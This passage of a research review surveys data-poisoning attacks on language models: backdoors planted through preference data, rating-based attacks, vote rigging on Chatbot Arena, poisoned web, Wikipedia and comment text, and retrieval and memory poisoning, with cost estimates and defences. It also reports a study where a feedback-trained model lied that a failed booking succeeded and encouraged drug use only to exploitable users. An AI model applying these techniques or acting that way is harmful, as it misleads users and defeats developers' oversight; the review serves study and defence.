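*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted this set-up to plant an opinion. The researchers poisoned 10% of the DPO comparisons so that a model would speak badly of AI whenever the subject came up, even if the user had not asked for a view. The attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% of the time on a Qwen model, even though both had learned to prefer the planted answer in nearly all of the poisoned training pairs.

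The researchers suggest that this happens because DPO only changes how likely one answer is relative to another. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing the planted answer and a one-in-100,000 chance of writing its rival. Training raises the planted answer's chance to one in 10,000 and lowers the rival's to one in a million. The planted answer is now 100 times as likely as its rival, but the model still almost never writes it.

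A model can probably also learn a fixed trigger phrase more easily than a whole subject, which would help explain why 0.5% was enough for the phrase and 10% did so little for the subject. The weaker result is more relevant to concerns about public opinion.

### Poisoning two stages at once

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned both the example answers and the preference data used to train four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They tried to plant a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that teach a model to refuse harmful requests made the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training afterwards brought that rate close to zero, so a developer testing the finished model would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

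It was only dormant, because a little poison in the preference data brought it back. These are the results for the smallest model with DPO:

| Refusal examples poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Harmful answers when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

The researchers present the second and fourth rows as two ways of corrupting the same share of the data, 1.5%, but the percentages refer to files of very different sizes. Based on the dataset size that Rando and Tramèr give, 1.5% of the comparisons is about 640 items. The split attack needs about 425 comparisons and 22 examples, or about 447 items in total.

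The combination mattered even more with PPO, the reinforcement learning method that Rando and Tramèr also used. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect on its own. Combining it with poisoned examples produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest. The examples introduce an answer that the feedback then reinforces, and the corrupted reward model prevents later training from removing it.

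When two attackers used different triggers without coordinating, their attacks did not strengthen each other in this way, and the later attacker's trigger had the larger effect. A clean round of DPO between the two poisoned stages also largely suppressed the early backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues did not test false claims, or whether planted web text could replace the poisoned examples.

### An attacker who can only prompt and rate

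All these attackers can change someone else's file, but Hillel and colleagues studied one who can only prompt a model and rate its answers. Their main experiments use KTO, a method that trains a model directly on individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, without needing pairs of answers to compare.

Feedback has the most effect when the model is torn between two answers. Suppose it gives a false answer with probability p and a true one otherwise. In a simple model of two competing answers, a thumbs-up for the false one pushes the model towards it in proportion to 1 − p, so a surprising answer teaches more than an expected one. But the attacker can reward the false answer only when it appears, which happens in a fraction p of attempts. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

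p × (1 − p)

If the model gives the false answer 1% of the time, the push is 0.0099. At 50% it is 0.25, about 25 times as much. At 99% it falls back to 0.0099, because the model has almost nothing left to learn. Also giving a thumbs-down whenever the model gives the true answer doubles the push, which is still largest at 50%.

The attacker therefore words the prompt so that the model chooses roughly at random between a true statement and a false one. This worked on quite different models. GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47%, and Zephyr-7B, the main model in the experiments, 68%. The GPT-5 result shows that a leading model of 2025 would follow such a prompt, but the researchers did not train GPT-5, so they did not test whether the ratings would have changed it.

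In the first experiment, the false claim was that an invented animal exists. The researchers trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attack and the rest from an ordinary public dataset. They then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal. It chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also contained the question an ordinary user might ask. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check would not have revealed the attack.

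Blind guessing between two options would give 50%, so a score of 51% suggests that the model has lost its preference for the truth. That is a serious failure, but it is different from adopting the falsehood. The 65% result is better evidence that the model had absorbed the claim.

The attack worked even better with false financial news, such as a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500, which the model chose 80.7% of the time, up from 34%. The high starting rate suggests that the model was already unsure about such questions, which helps the attacker according to the formula above.

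The researchers then diluted the attack, using only 100 poisoned ratings alongside 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. They attribute this to the poisoned ratings all pushing the model in one direction, while the ordinary ratings are about other things and so don't counteract them.

Rando and Tramèr concluded nearly the opposite, that the share of poisoned data matters more than the amount, because two passes through data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass through data with 5%. Hillel and colleagues tested the question more directly by fixing the number of poisoned ratings and adding clean ones, but they stopped at a hundred clean ratings for each poisoned one. A popular chatbot could collect millions of ratings between updates, far more than the 10,000 in their experiment.

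### Why open-ended answers are harder to corrupt

A voter in Eastmere would not hand the chatbot two statements and ask it to pick one. They would ask whether the barrier is safe. Hillel and colleagues ran this kind of test too, with GPT-4o judging whether each answer repeated the falsehood, and the results were much weaker. In the table, 200 of the 2,000 training items are poisoned in every row:

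| Content and method | Chooses the poisoned option | Produces it in an open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, attacker supplies the answers | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animal, attacker only prompts and rates | 51% or 65% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news, attacker only prompts and rates | 80.7% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure computer code, attacker only prompts and rates | 53% | 60% |
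| Invented animal, attacker only prompts and rates, DPO instead of KTO | 11% | 5% |

Larger attacks did not help much with the animal or the news either. The researchers tried training sets of up to 5,000 items with up to 40% of them poisoned, and the model still went back to its usual answers. In a preliminary run with 10,000 items, half of them poisoned, it repeated the falsehood in 16% of its answers. An attacker would have to supply 5,000 ratings to do this, far more than an ordinary user would. Hillel and colleagues expect more volume to close the gap, but they are extrapolating from this one run.

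The first row helps explain what went wrong. When the attacker could attach the false answer to the plain question, 200 items were enough to make the model repeat it in 93% of open answers. So feedback training can insert a new "fact", but the prompt-and-rate attacker cannot easily get the model to carry it over from a contrived prompt to a normal question.

The attack did carry over for code. After the attacker rewarded code that skips a standard security check, the model skipped the check in 60% of open-ended tasks. The model could already write code with or without the check, so the attack only had to change which it usually did. Hillel and colleagues suspect that this is easier than contradicting what a model has already learned. If so, an opponent in Eastmere would have more success teaching the chatbot to dwell on the barrier's cost than teaching it about a collapse that never happened.

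The DPO results are also weak. Hillel and colleagues describe them as comparable to the KTO results, but 11% is much closer to the model's starting 5% than to 51%. The results do suggest that the training method matters a good deal, and an outsider doesn't get to choose it.

### Models that find the users who reward manipulation

Ratings can corrupt a model even if no user means any harm. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on the reactions of simulated users played by other language models. To earn good ratings, the model learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. In a flight-booking task where the booking tool always failed, it learned to say the booking had gone through, because users who heard about the error gave bad ratings.

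The researchers then changed the mix of users so that, in conversations modelled on therapy, only 2% would reward the chatbot for encouraging something harmful, such as drug use. The model still learned to recognise those users from their background information, and it encouraged harmful behaviour only in them while giving everyone else proper advice. It did so even when the background information did not describe those users as gullible.

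The rewards favour a model that tells the two groups apart, because only such a model gets a thumbs-up from both. Giving everyone good advice loses the approval of the 2%, and giving everyone bad advice loses that of the other 98%. A majority of honest raters therefore protects people only to the extent that the model treats everyone alike.

Williams and colleagues point out that users could exploit this by training a model to behave harmfully towards people with their own profile. However, such targeting partly hinders an attacker who wants to mislead strangers, because if the chatbot learns to tell the collapse story only to people who resemble the opponent, the undecided voters never hear it.

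Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the problem, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model scored the same as before training. The remedies were also unreliable. Mixing in safety data, even as three quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations but improved the test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and instead started talking users out of the trip.

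The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. But no real people took part in the experiments, and Williams and colleagues call one of the settings unrealistic. They rely on a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which used human evaluators and found that RLHF can teach models to make people rate wrong answers as right.

### Honest ratings from carefully chosen raters

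In the experiments so far, somebody gives a dishonest or unwise rating. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) showed that a model can shift even if every rating is sincere. The attacker decides who rates what, as a contractor managing raters might. The attacker can guess from past ratings that one person is strict about health advice and another about politics, and assign items accordingly. Everyone does the same amount of work and every item gets the same number of raters, so an audit of those numbers would find nothing odd.

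The researchers tested this on existing judgements of whether a chatbot's replies were safe. They selected three judgements from each of 104 people and trained a small language model to score new replies. The effect was real but inconsistent. In one split of the data, the share of new replies that the model flagged as unsafe rose from 15.64% to 72.37%. In another it rose only from 0% to 5.02%, and in the largest test the change could have been due to chance.

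The trained model is a scorer, not a chatbot. Reward models are also scorers, however, and a developer could pass the slant on by training a chatbot against a slanted one. In a similar test with video ratings, the attacker had less influence when a rule that ignored past ratings fixed some of the assignments in advance.

### Rigged votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use for reward models, so it gives some idea of how well a large, real collection of votes would withstand a few dishonest voters.

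*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that hiding models' names offers little protection, since a simple program could recognise a chosen model from its answers with more than 95% accuracy. In simulations of dishonest voting on past data, it took 3,127 false votes to lift the fifth-placed model to first and 163 to push the fourth-placed model down one place. The leading models each had between about 14,500 and 77,500 real votes, but neighbouring models probably had nearly equal scores, so a few votes could reverse their order.

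In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a more efficient method. A given model appears in only about 1% of contests, so an attacker who waits for it wastes most of their effort. But Bradley–Terry scores depend on all the comparisons together, so a vote between two other models can help the target, for instance by lowering the score of a rival ranked just above it. In simulations starting from about 1.7 million real votes, a few hundred rigged votes improved a model's rank.

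Defences can make an attack much more expensive. Without them, the first team estimated that an attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the program that recognises the model. If the site accepted each prompt only once, the team estimated that every new prompt would cost the attacker about $2.20. Lifting the fifth-placed model to first would take around 206,000 prompts, most of them wasted on contests without the target, and would cost roughly $450,000. The team also tried to spot attackers by their unusual preferences. This caught careless attackers, but others could avoid detection by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the target was absent.

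Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote, and in early 2025 its operators knew of no attempt to rig its rankings. These studies address only the first of the four links. They show that strangers can add false votes to a large public collection fairly cheaply if no defenses raise the cost. A false vote changes a ranking, but it would affect a model only if a developer trained on the votes.

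### From test models to commercial chatbots

Nobody has published a test of these attacks on the feedback system of a commercial chatbot. Researchers have poisoned only small, openly available models, and Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have safeguards that outsiders cannot examine. We can't infer from the GPT-4o incident, in which honest users broadly leaned the same way, whether 200 ratings about one flood barrier would have any effect. Outsiders don't know how many ratings a company keeps, how much weight it gives each one, or whether it trains on them at all.

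Filtering is the obvious safeguard, but the published evidence on it is mostly discouraging. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested statistical filters on poisoned preference pairs for image generators. Filters based on the reward model's scores caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs when set to discard 5% of the clean ones. With 10,000 clean pairs and 100 poisoned ones, such a filter would discard 500 clean pairs and at most eight or nine poisoned ones. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on crowdsourced example answers. Most configurations found no poison because the planted examples looked like ordinary ones.

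In both results, the attackers could write or choose natural-looking material. An attacker who can only prompt and rate is in a worse position, because the attack depends on an odd kind of prompt that few honest users would write. A filter might remove most of these prompts, but this is a guess, since Hillel and colleagues did not test one, and an attacker could respond by disguising the prompts. A developer could also limit how many ratings it accepts from one account. The attacker would then need many accounts, and costs would rise much as they do on the leaderboards.

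Where a program can check the answers, the surest protection is to train without ratings, using methods such as GRPO. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program scores them by fixed rules, and training favours the answers that scored better than the rest of the group. Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because it uses no outside preference labels that an attacker could corrupt. They note that other researchers have poisoned GRPO in one setting, decentralised training, where strangers' computers generate the answers.

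This closes the entry point only for answers that a program can check, which don't include a chatbot's account of the risks of a flood barrier. To rate answers like that, developers still depend on people's judgement, or on models that learned from it.

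## Experiments that plant text where training data is collected

In pretraining, a model learns directly from the text it is given, so an attacker who writes web pages can teach it a falsehood without first getting a chatbot to say it and then rewarding the answer. The difficulty is getting a developer to collect those pages. Most early research on poisoning assumed that developers would collect the attacker's text, then studied what happened afterward.

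### Tampering with known sources

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines ways to guarantee that planted material gets into training data. Publishers of large image collections often release only a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains can choose what later developers download from it. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M, or 0.01% of the collection. They looked for signs that somebody had already done this and found none.

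Their other route matters more for language models. Developers train on periodic copies of Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before they do keeps it permanently. From public edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits well could get false text into the copied versions of 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits, and they acknowledge that limits on editing speed and bans would probably lower the figure.

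Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, calculated what this would mean for one open training set. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of it, so an attacker could have poisoned up to 0.27% of the whole set. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer open training set, for which the same calculation gives about 0.004%. The two Wikipedia shares may not be measured in the same units, and developers often give Wikipedia extra weight, but an attacker today would probably have to plant text elsewhere on the web too.

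Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of planted text by training models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from invented conversations. In these conversations, an assistant always preferred one product to a competitor, such as HP printers to Epson, or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as which of two rivers is longer. The conversations contained no trigger phrase. After the researchers tuned the models on clean example answers and clean preference data, the models still leaned towards the planted answers on new questions about the same comparisons; one 7-billion-parameter model, for example, wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

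So a planted preference can outlast later training, at least at this very large dose. Zhang and colleagues wrote 40 training questions for each of 100 comparisons, and filling 100 million tokens with such short conversations implies that each one appeared hundreds of times. A real developer's duplicate filter might have removed most of the copies. The researchers tested much smaller doses only for a different attack, in which a trigger makes the model write gibberish.

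### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to measure poisoned text as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of ten trillion tokens is ten billion tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise the model, but 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

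Souly and colleagues planted a triggered malfunction rather than a belief. The model produced gibberish after a particular string of characters and behaved normally otherwise. Anyone who typed that string would immediately notice the problem. In a smaller experiment, the trigger made the model switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. They did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

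The result may not carry over to beliefs about well-known subjects. An odd trigger string appears nowhere else in the training text, so no amount of clean text contradicts what the model learned about it. Many true statements contradict a false claim about vaccines, and a larger training set contains more of them. The Eastmere barrier is a data void, so a claim about it is more like the trigger string. This reasoning suggests that a near-constant number of documents might be enough in a data void but not elsewhere, which the experiments described here do not test.

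### From comment box to training text

An attacker without access to Wikipedia's schedule or a lapsed domain can still post comments. Graf and colleagues' rates from the Eastmere example (3.4% for finding comments, 71.9% for text extraction and 5.5% for filtering) give each attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training text. To get 250 planted documents into the training text, an attacker would need roughly

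250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts

Most of these attempts end as soon as the attacker's program finds no comment section. The attacker would have to post only about 6,300 comments, which automated software could easily do.

On the other hand, the 3.4% includes every page with comments, even those that require an account. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (about 23%) accepted posts without an account. An attacker who used only those pages would need about 820,000 attempts. Some sites also have protections against automated posting that are not visible in an archived page.

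The 5.5% is the combined result of three filters. Simple rules about features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left. Pages with genuine comments did only slightly better overall, at 7.2%. The filters evaluate whole pages, so a short comment probably has little effect on whether a page is kept. This may also be why planted comments did not survive significantly more often when GPT-4.1 repeatedly revised them using feedback from the filters.

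Anyone can buy advertisements on other people's pages, but they fail as a way to get text into training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on archived pages and found no text advertisements. In 92.9% of the slots they found only an empty placeholder, because a browser loads the advertisement later by running a program that Common Crawl's crawler does not run. They then visited 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that does run such programs. Most of the slots now filled, but usually with a frame whose contents the crawler could not read as part of the page. About 5.6% of the advertising units contained readable text, but advertisers had written none of it.

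Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison with GPT-4o-mini. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, an instruction-repeating attack in 1.0%, and the trigger for an attack meant to unlock harmful answers in 6.7%. But claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting is therefore a good defence against the sort of malfunction that Souly and colleagues planted but a poor one against false beliefs, since a faithful paraphrase of a false sentence is still false.

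### How much survives instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues next trained models on planted preferences between Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring one brand, planted 40 of them and kept the other 20 for testing. The score is how often a model assigns a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%.

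The table gives the rise in that score, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size. Instruction tuning here means training on clean example answers.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.1% of tokens planted | After tuning, 0.1% planted | After tuning, 0.001% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +1.8 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +3.1 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +4.2 |
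| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +2.3 |

Before tuning, all five models picked up the preference about equally well. Tuning then removed most of it, and more from the larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, using a hundred times as much poison made almost no difference to what was left. Each pair of brands had only 20 test questions, so an effect of two or three points could be partly noise. Most real comments would not have labels marking question and answer. When the planted text had no such labels, the effect in the largest model was −0.3 points.

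The trend in Graf and colleagues' results covers only five small models and one tuning recipe, so it doesn't show that a leading chatbot would lose the effects of the poison entirely. Even among those five the trend isn't smooth, since the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept more than the 709-million one. Zhang and colleagues still found planted preferences after tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear effect of size. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a triggered behaviour planted in pretraining survived clean post-training and became stronger as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. That behaviour was an action and not a belief, so the finding doesn't directly contradict Graf and colleagues, but it means nobody can assume that size protects a model.

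Tuning may also suppress a preference without erasing it. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, clean preference training seemed to remove a backdoor, but a little more poisoned data brought it back. However, commercial post-training is much longer than the two passes over example answers used here, and might remove more.

Zhang and colleagues and Graf and colleagues both scored the models by comparing prepared answers. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments with ratings, models often chose a false statement that they almost never wrote in an open answer, so the scores in the first two studies may overstate what a user would see.

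### The gap between 250 documents and a planted preference

The estimate of 190,000 attempts and the results on brands come from the same paper but involve very different amounts of poisoned text. The target of 250 documents comes from the gibberish backdoor, whose documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in all. Graf and colleagues' planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain only about 12,500 tokens.

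The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion tokens. The highest dose was 52 million planted tokens, equal to about a million comments, and the lowest was equal to about 10,000 comments. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try to plant comments on nearly 800 million pages for the highest dose and nearly eight million for the lowest. A commercial model is trained on at least ten trillion tokens, so the attacker would need almost 200 times as many pages if the effect on beliefs depends on the planted share of the data rather than the number of planted documents.

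These numbers make the attack look much harder for an opponent who wants to shift a general preference between famous brands. They are less informative about Eastmere, where the model would have little other text to learn from. A comment campaign could also target pages about flood defences or the town instead of random ones. Graf and colleagues warn that speakers of languages with little text online may also be more exposed, because an attacker can more easily write a noticeable share of the text in those languages.

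### Medical falsehoods

Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training set and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. They report a 4.8% increase in harmful content, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. A summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), says that even a small amount of false information could produce harmful models.

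The $5 covers only writing the 2,000 articles, not getting them onto pages that a crawler visits and past the filters. Judging by Graf and colleagues' estimate, that seems to be the hard part. The study is still closer to the Eastmere case than the gibberish experiments are, because the planted articles made plausible false claims about a subject with plenty of competing accurate text.

The poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, so a developer would probably not have noticed the poisoning. The researchers caught 91.9% of the harmful answers by checking the models' output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things like drugs and diseases. Roughly one in five of the alarms was false. The check also requires a database of accepted facts,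 and nobody has compiled one for flood barriers in small towns.

### Clean data that makes poison stronger

Training a small model on a suspicious batch of data can fail to reveal the batch's effect, as *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words, and a second model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, written for other users by a model without the German instruction, the second model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

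Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine two things, the number task and the name. The model cannot tell which of them goes with German, and it mostly settles on the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The clean examples show the same task without the German influence, which leaves only the name. The researchers express this in a simple formula for L, the share of the planted trait that appears when someone uses the name:

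L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The variable q ranges from 0, if the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, if they match it. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples reduces the last term from 30 to about 0.015 and raises L to 76%. If the added examples are unrelated, L stays at 3%.

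The effect does not depend on hidden signals from another model. Training Qwen3-8B on 600 examples that answered requests from a user named Michael with outdated bird names made it answer him in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples that answered other users' requests with current bird names raised the rate to 71.9%.

The trigger can be an ordinary word, which is worrying for public beliefs because people do type "Michael" and would type the name of their town. But Clarke and colleagues planted a language and a manner of speaking, not a claim, and they used two small language models that had already been pretrained. The German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instruction data. Web text is a mixture of nearly everything, and no one knows whether it would strengthen or weaken a given piece of poison.

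### What developers could do about it

Poisoned text that activists made for real use has already reached public training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced three tools meant to waste crawlers' time or feed them errors. It found 564 documents from these tools in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a published training set. In a test of code from one of the tools, 66.5% of the samples contained made-up facts or faulty programming, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filtering process, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. Such filters check whether a document looks well formed, so fluent text can pass even when it is false.

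The defences that Carlini and colleagues propose work against tampering with known sources. Dataset publishers can attach a cryptographic hash to each item, a fingerprint that changes if the item does, and developers can reject any item that no longer matches its hash. Publishers of six of the ten datasets in the study adopted hashes. Hashes don't protect against text that was already false when the publisher first collected it. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or hold back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them.

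Graf and colleagues propose three further measures, none of which they tested:

- Treat comments separately from the rest of a page, either by removing them or by filtering them on their own.
- Use provenance, meaning where a text came from, to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.
- Compare copies of a page from different crawls, and treat newly added comments as riskier.

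Removing comments would close this route almost completely, if the software can find them all. Finding them should be easier because 85.2% of the pages with comments used WordPress, the most common platform. The developer would lose some useful discussion and would have to decide what to do about forums, where users write everything. Removing comments also would not affect pages that the attacker owns, or state-made text such as the Pravda pages found in Common Crawl or the Chinese state news that researchers have used for extra pretraining.

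Weighting by provenance is cruder because it penalises a whole page for having an open comment form. That could backfire in a data void. If the only honest account of the Eastmere barrier is on a local blog with open comments, the developer would give less weight to the only source that contradicts the opponent.

Developers who already use Common Crawl can compare crawls with little extra work, since it regularly publishes new ones. But people also add genuine comments after a page first appears, so the fact that a comment is new is only weak evidence of an attack. The same claim appearing on many unrelated pages between two crawls would be stronger evidence. An attacker could try to avoid detection by posting slowly and varying the wording, but that would take more effort. If a developer held back all recent comments, the model would have less information about recent events.

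Website owners could help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people post, but they have little reason to do so to protect someone else's model. To find out how much any of this matters at commercial scale, Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that a developer plant harmless backdoors in its own training data, in different amounts, and check which ones remain when the model is ready for release.

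## Experiments that corrupt what a deployed model reads

When a chatbot uses retrieval, software turns the user's question into search queries, ranks the pages it finds, and passes extracts to the model, which writes an answer and usually cites its sources. Notes saved from past chats can reach the model in the same way. Text planted in these pages or notes bypasses the filters that developers apply to training data, and it appears alongside a handful of other extracts instead of among trillions of training tokens.

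### Planting pages for live chatbots to find

In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked him the best hot dog eater among technology journalists, citing a contest in South Dakota that never happened. Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. He had also invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, and Google's AI summary included them when the interviewer searched for them during the recording.

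Hardly anyone else had written about either subject, so the pages had little competition. A Business Insider reporter then published a rival hot dog ranking with herself on top, but it failed. Germain thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and a few blogs had already repeated his claim, though the BBC article said it was untrue.

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on ten AI search products, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search and several Chinese services. They first recorded which websites each product tended to cite, then published articles on nine of these sites where ordinary users could post. Each article contained invented phrases or numbers so the researchers could recognise their material in an answer.

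Eight of the ten products cited an article about a made-up concept within a week. The results were weaker for an opinion on a subject that people already discussed. These are the rates from the day each product first cited the planted material:

| Subject | Products that cited it | Answers citing it | Answers repeating its invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
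| Made-up product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The choice of website mattered more than the number of posts. In a separate comparison, articles on favoured platforms always appeared first, while 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site were not cited within a week. Germain may have succeeded on his own site where the WordPress posts failed because a known journalist's website ranks better than one set up for an experiment. The WordPress posts were also competing with an article on a favoured platform.

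Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. The firm published 13 posts in 28 minutes, and the Chinese chatbot Doubao cited one of them within an hour of the last post. This was a single purchase, so it shows that such a service can work but not how often it does.

In nearly all of these tests, the question was about the invented thing itself, but a voter in Eastmere would ask whether the flood barrier is safe, without mentioning a collapse. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), comes closer to that situation. It studies deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. The researchers found that different questions on one topic often led an agent to the same few Reddit threads, Wikipedia articles or videos, so an attacker could add a sentence to one of those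 pages without knowing what anyone would ask.

The experiment altered search results on their way to three open research agents and left the real web untouched. When an agent received a search extract with as few as 13 added words, 38–51% of its reports mentioned whatever the words promoted. One report recommended a restaurant that does not exist to somebody who had asked for good Mexican food near Austin. Altering the extract alone can influence a report because, as *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found, models with web search often answer from the extracts without opening the page.

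These percentages exclude runs in which the search engine did not return the altered text. The researchers could not run the full attack on OpenAI's or Google's research agents without planting material on the live web. They found that 12.1% of the citations in Google's reports led to pages that users can write on. Ignoring all of these pages stopped the attack on the open agents but made their reports worse.

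### Writing into an assistant's memory

A planted memory can affect one person's answers for months, while a planted page affects an answer only if a search finds it. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were putting hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

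Microsoft's security team checked links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 real companies, in fields including health and finance. Free tools had made the trick about as easy as installing a website plugin. Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many assistants gave different advice afterwards. It says the results varied between assistants, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce the behaviour in its own product, Copilot.

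An instruction to remember something is fairly easy to look for, and Microsoft lists words that security teams can search for. A plain false statement contains much less that a filter could detect. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested such statements on Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's own company makes. Earlier attacks were more elaborate. PoisonedRAG (2024), for example, optimised its planted texts against the search software and succeeded about 90% of the time with five texts per question.

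Karunanidhi's attacker can add memories through an untrusted channel, such as a web page the assistant reads, and knows roughly what the user will ask. The attacker cannot read, change or delete existing memories, alter the ranking, or make a planted memory look more trustworthy. The attacker also cannot test different wordings, so the planted text has to work the first time.

The test used 120 questions about long chat histories, such as how many playlists the user has. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in conversational language. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of all memories. The assistant's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The system fetched 15 memories per question, of which three were false on average. A false memory always ranked first because the attacker had reused the question's wording.

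Aegis screens everything before storing it. The screening caught 83.2% of a standard set of hidden instructions but none of the 360 false memories. Karunanidhi argues that no text-only filter could do much better, because a false number of playlists looks just like a true one. A filter with access to outside facts might do better, but there may be no outside record of a private detail or a barrier in a small town.

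### Ranking by provenance

The system's other defence is to rank memories partly by provenance, so that the user's own conversations count for more than web content. Leaving out some smaller terms, each memory's score is

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

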